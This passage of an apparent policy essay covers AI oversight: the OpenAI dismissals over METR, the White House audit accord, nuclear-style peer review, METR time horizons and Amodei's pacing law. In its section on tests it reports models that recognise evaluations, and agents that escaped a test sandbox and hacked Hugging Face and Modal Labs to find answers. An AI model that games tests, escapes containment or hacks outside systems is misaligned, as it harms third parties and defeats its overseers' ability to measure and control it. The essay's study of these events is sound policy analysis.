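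The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle who is right, because the evidence about what the researchers shared is confidential. A company may dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and labs will let evaluators in only if they trust staff to follow the rules. But even on OpenAI's account, the employer decides what its safety researchers may tell an outside expert. Haas expects members of an epistemic community to follow the evidence even when it goes against their employer's interests. That is harder for people who could lose their jobs over a disputed conversation.

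The dismissals did not end OpenAI's cooperation with METR. Two weeks later, METR published the results of a three-week test, run with a researcher from Redwood Research, that had found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. A lab can evidently tolerate public criticism that it has arranged to receive, but it will be hard to measure how the dismissals affect employees' willingness to offer unsolicited criticism.

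### Who checks the White House accord

The September 2026 accord is meant to make outside review routine at Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now called SpaceX in official statements). Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees are supposed to check the companies' controls on cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and on models that break into other systems, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

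The original text contained no dates, but the companies accepted some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates. By 31 December 2026, each company should form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first board committee meeting on compliance. The schedule sets no deadline for an auditor to finish.

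National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties, no supervising agency and no technical standards for what an auditor must test. The auditor assesses whether controls work "as intended", which in practice means as the company intended. A lab that intends to monitor everything its AI agents do and a lab that intends to monitor only a tenth of it could therefore both pass their audits. Experts could help most by agreeing on what adequate controls look like, so that auditors could compare a company's controls with something other than its own plan.

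Each company can also choose its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work, the auditors reported more honestly and the factories polluted less. Lee and Hedlin similarly recommend that an industry body or government agency choose and pay the auditors of AI companies.

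### The antitrust suit

The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly and develop safety standards together, which is legally risky for competitors. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

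Similar public statements do not prove a conspiracy, so the suit may fail. But American courts have been unsympathetic to competitors who restrict competition in the name of safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The court held that the society's argument, that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, was no defence.

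Of the three kinds of standard, those that burden companies more also carry more legal risk. Companies that agree on how to score a test give their customers little to complain about. A shared duty to hire auditors raises costs but still leaves each company free to sell what it likes. An agreement to hold back better models looks much more like an ordinary cartel, because customers get less than they would have under competition. Labs can avoid most of this risk if a law imposes the limit on all of them. In the United States, antitrust law is therefore another reason experts and companies would struggle to sustain a limit without government backing. In November the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

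### Peer review among nuclear operators

American nuclear power, another dangerous industry, found a way to share embarrassing evidence after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of the year, nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, and every company that ran a reactor joined. Joseph Rees tells its story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

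The title refers to the companies' motive. They believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, and American law also required every reactor operator to help pay compensation after a major accident at any plant. Each company therefore had a financial interest in how well the others ran their reactors.

INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other companies, who watch operators at work and can recognize a badly run control room. The company gets a confidential report and a grade. Rees describes how INPO then showed the grades to the heads of all the companies at a private annual meeting, where nobody wanted the lowest grade. The industry's insurer added financial pressure by requiring companies to belong to INPO.

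Embarrassment did not always make a company act. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left. The private reviewers had found the problem, but it took a regulator that could close the plant to make the company act.

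For a system like INPO's to work in AI, an accident at one lab would have to hurt the others badly enough to outweigh what they lose by sharing. Suppose a rival's accident would cost a lab $100 million through new rules and lost trust, and sharing a safety lesson would reduce the chance of that accident from 5% to 2%. Sharing the lesson is then worth $3 million to the lab. It will share if it loses $1 million in business by doing so, but not if it loses $10 million. Nuclear companies lost almost nothing by sharing, because most of them had regional monopolies in the 1980s. AI labs compete for nearly all their customers, and some might gain customers from a rival's accident. INPO did survive when many electricity markets later opened to competition, which suggests that an established system can withstand more rivalry than a new one.

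Reviewers would also have to judge a lab's safety without learning how to copy its models. This seems feasible for monitoring and security, where a visitor can check whether an alarm works without seeing the training method. It is much harder for questions like the one METR investigated. INPO's teams got much of their skill from staff on loan from other companies, but most AI labs would not welcome reviewers from a competitor, so AI would need more experts who work for none of the labs. Those experts would also have to agree on what good practice is. INPO's reviewers could compare similar reactors by their unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses, but AI has no measures as well established.

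Someone would also need the power to stop a lab that ignored its reviewers. The European Commission can keep a model off the European market, but no American agency has powers over frontier labs comparable to the nuclear regulator's. Nearly every company would also have to join, because an accident at one that hadn't could damage the whole industry. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, nor did any Chinese company.

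Nuclear companies extended peer review across a political divide. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, operators from East and West met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members review one another's plants in confidence. Soviet and American operators feared the same kind of accident, and neither side thought a better-run power station would give the other a strategic advantage. American and Chinese labs might accept similar reviews of how they contain their AI agents. But confidential reports mainly help the people who run the plants. A government deciding whether to limit its own labs also needs evidence about its rival's labs, which a system that relies on confidentiality can't easily provide.

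## Rapid AI progress: does it weaken expert agreement or make states need it more?

Even with full access to a frontier lab, an outside evaluator may finish its report after the lab has moved on to a stronger model. Rapid progress can therefore make findings and tests obsolete before experts have agreed on them. But it also produces the uncertainty and shocks that, in Haas's theory, prompt leaders to ask experts for advice.

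### How quickly AI outgrows a test

The best-known measure of AI's speed is METR's time horizon, which rates a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, roughly of the form

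p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

If b is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon has a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task. The chance rises to 50% after two doublings of the horizon and to 94% after six, at which point a test of such tasks would be nearly saturated.

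*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so six doublings would take less than two years. The table shows how much the horizon would grow at that rate while experts did various kinds of work.

| Work | Time | Doublings | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR's assessment of Anthropic** | 11 weeks | 0.7 | 1.6 times |
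| **The Network's guide, from the San Diego meeting to publication** | 7 months | 1.9 | about 4 times |
| **A yearly review of a rule** | 12 months | 3.3 | about 10 times |
| **A formal standard** | 3 years | 10 | about 1,000 times |

ISO estimates that a standard usually takes three years from proposal to publication. The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI took longer over one of its first tasks, a standard for basic concepts and terms. The committee first met in April 2018 and published the standard in July 2022.

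The European Union has had similar trouble. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they gave up part of their consensus procedure to save time, letting small groups finish the most delayed drafts and allowing publication without the usual final vote. They still aimed only for the end of 2026, months after the duties that rely on the standards were due to begin. The EU has since postponed those duties, which cover high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants.

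Experts can work faster outside the formal standards bodies. Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models in about ten months, finishing in July 2025. But the code is voluntary, and the AI Act had already settled the main duties, so the experts had less to negotiate.

### What lasts longer than a test

Even if the time horizon, the length of tasks a model can complete, grows a thousandfold while a standard is being written over three years, the standard will be much less outdated than that figure suggests. The time horizon doesn't measure danger, and some good practices stay useful as models improve. For example, evaluators should hold back some test questions for the final score whether a model can do an hour's work or a month's.

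METR's own measure has already held up through one change of tests. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks and new testing infrastructure. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals. METR left out 19 other models, partly because some were no longer public, which shows that evaluators can't always repeat a test.

The new tasks were soon outdated, though. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and by November public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks. If METR wanted 50 new 32-hour tasks and had two people attempt each one, the attempts would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. At the current rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 32 hours within a month. Even if a measurement standard doesn't need a hegemon, somebody has to keep paying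 for new tests.

AI has not yet made designing evaluations much easier. When METR asked models to do it, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are better at tasks a computer can check than at deciding what is worth testing.

### Experts disagree about the speed

How quickly standards go out of date is disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolating METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do in real work, which is messier than a benchmark. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where labs can easily check answers and train models on the results. The speed-up may therefore not extend to everything a safety standard must cover.

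OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports part of Naam's argument with internal data. It estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. A rough curve through these numbers gives a horizon of a little over two hours in October, far below METR's 27 hours, and a doubling time of about five months. Progress looks even slower by Naam's preferred measure, the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time.

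But even with a five-month doubling time, the horizon would grow about 150-fold while a committee spent three years on a standard. The disagreement matters more for limits, because an expert who doesn't know whether a dangerous ability is one year away or four can't tell a government how soon it must act or how long a limit will stay appropriate.

More data may not settle this quickly. METR found that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that AI let them work up to 12 times faster, but Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence of how much the whole company had sped up.

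### Models that recognise tests

A test can also become misleading while it is still difficult. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. People scored 92%, but the models were already far above chance.

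A model that detects a test may behave well only during the test. Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic or by studying records of real use, but AI companies hold most of those records. Rapid AI progress therefore makes experts more dependent on the companies' cooperation, because public tests become less informative.

Models can also cheat on tests. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. It had weakened the safeguards that normally make a model refuse some requests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape the test environment and reach the internet. They had worked out that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff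 sign letter calling for mechanisms* reports that they targeted Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, over four days before the intrusion ended.

The attack made it impossible to treat the test as an ordinary measurement of hacking skill. It also gave governments the kind of shock that Haas describes.

### What governments did after the attack

The attack was not the only incident of its kind. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents left test environments and hacked other systems.

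Several official steps followed the July attack. In late August the European Commission asked developers about safety and monitoring, and by mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain their models, according to The Next Web. In September the United States and China agreed to set up their incident channel, and the White House accord included controls on models that break into other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies.

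Experts shaped some of these steps, mostly through earlier work. European officials had detailed questions to ask because the experts who wrote the EU's code had already covered loss of control. This fits Cross's view that governments listen to groups established before a crisis. But the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, so it might have sent its requests even without the attack. Some lawyers also think the AI Act exempts tests like OpenAI's as research.

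The American accord adopted outside review, which evaluators had long wanted, but let companies choose their reviewers. Many of the relevant experts work for the companies that signed it. We therefore can't easily tell whether the White House took expert advice or agreed to terms that the industry would tolerate.

The attack had a clearer effect inside OpenAI. Researchers' documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, and it grew faster after the company responded to the attack. Some of the increase came from hiring and some from researchers who changed subjects.

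However, it led people to support different policies. The Indian Express reports that prominent people in the industry responded by promoting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, while others wanted tools to slow development. The experts could also draw different lessons from the agents' behavior. A standard for containing agents might be enough if the main problem was a weak test environment, but if it was how persistently the agents sought the answers, a more capable model might do the same thing outside a test.

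Amodei took the more worrying view. He warned that within six to 12 months misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This is interpretation in Haas's sense, but the leaders heard it from the head of a company with much to gain or lose from the rules that followed.

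### Asking for the means to slow down

A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, about 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably.

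The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that this let people sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down. The signatories' comments show how much they still disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan both signed, then disagreed four months later about using perplexity as a limit.

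John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI lab Thinking Machines, thought the letter was useful because it made the possible need for coordination common knowledge. That could help if the labs face an assurance problem, but it would do little to stop a lab that wanted to race whatever the others did.

The employees also asked the world's strongest AI power for help, explaining that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Although they include many of the people who best understand the technology, they did not expect their agreement to be enough.

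### Amodei's speed limit

In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

- Labs would assess the risks when they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
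- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators would have access much like an employee's.
- Labs would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, with an exception for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- An agency would set capability thresholds that labs could not pass without matching improvements in safety.

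The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it speeds up the development of the next one. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, and its assessment of Anthropic took 78 days. A similar assessment could fit within a 90-day wait, but not a 60-day one. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would barely cover one run of METR's time-horizon tests. None of these periods would give governments enough time to negotiate a new international test, so they would need to agree on one beforehand.

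A lab that waited alone could fall behind. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. A law could bind all the American labs, but Amodei puts their lead over Chinese models at only six to 12 months, and several delays could erase that lead. The plan therefore includes tighter controls on China's access to chips and data centres, so the time for experts to do their work would depend partly on American power.

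Critics disagree about whether the plan gives regulators too much power or too little. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei has no plan for holding officials accountable, and that the leading labs would write the rules. This is a serious objection to giving any one agency final authority. But the rules would apply only to frontier developers, so they would not directly burden small companies like Argil.

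Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts that it would bind a reluctant lab. Most major labs already test their models, and a company could write a risk report that met the requirements while telling regulators little. Zvi also thinks labs have so far given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, because they still have secrets to protect. Common Dreams reports that other safety experts think the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

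These objections concern enforcement more than speed, since a wait helps only if someone can make the lab act on what evaluators find.

### Fixing a number or a way to change it

Experts can write a limit as a fixed number, such as an amount of computing power, or as a procedure for setting the number and changing it later.

A numerical threshold is easier to check but goes out of date. Suppose that training a model with an ability experts consider dangerous takes 10²⁶ operations today, and that better methods cut this to a third every year. A rule that covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would cover such a model now, but after just over two years a developer could build one with the same ability and still comply with the rule.

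Anthropic's framework of June 2026 is meant to allow for rapid progress. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and have large AI revenues or research budgets. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company wants a review at least once a year and an eventual move to thresholds based on capability. At the rate METR currently measures, the time horizon would grow about tenfold between yearly reviews, so the framework would need a way to trigger an earlier review.

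The Montreal Protocol shows that states can agree to revise limits as knowledge changes. Its members review their controls at least every four years, using assessments by expert panels. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The change binds every member without new ratification. Governments have used this procedure repeatedly to phase chemicals out sooner, though available substitutes helped.

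Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, similarly argues that companies should adopt provisional safety rules early and improve them through revision, because mature risk research could take decades. Karnofsky suggests that critics focus less on the rigor of the first version and more on how often companies revise it and whether they resolve its open questions. This approach suits process standards, since a lab can start outside reviews before anyone has perfected them. It is riskier for limits, because a company under commercial pressure can also weaken a rule when revising it.

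A revisable limit also requires more trust in experts than a fixed one, because a government that accepts a procedure for revising the limit may later have to obey a decision it dislikes. The United States would not endorse even the UN's scientific panel, which has no power to make decisions. Amodei suggests that CAISSI could set the American thresholds, but the administration has already stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Beijing is unlikely to accept the centre's judgement, and Washington would be just as wary of a Chinese agency.

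Rivals could reduce the need for trust by deciding in advance what happens to a limit when experts can't agree. If the limit lapses unless both sides renew it, a state that wants to race can escape it just by delaying the review. If it stays in force until both sides agree to change it, that state can't escape it by delaying, though the limit may become too outdated to protect anyone. A limit that tightens automatically until both sides approve a new one would put the most pressure on them to keep their experts talking, but it would also be the hardest to get either side to accept.
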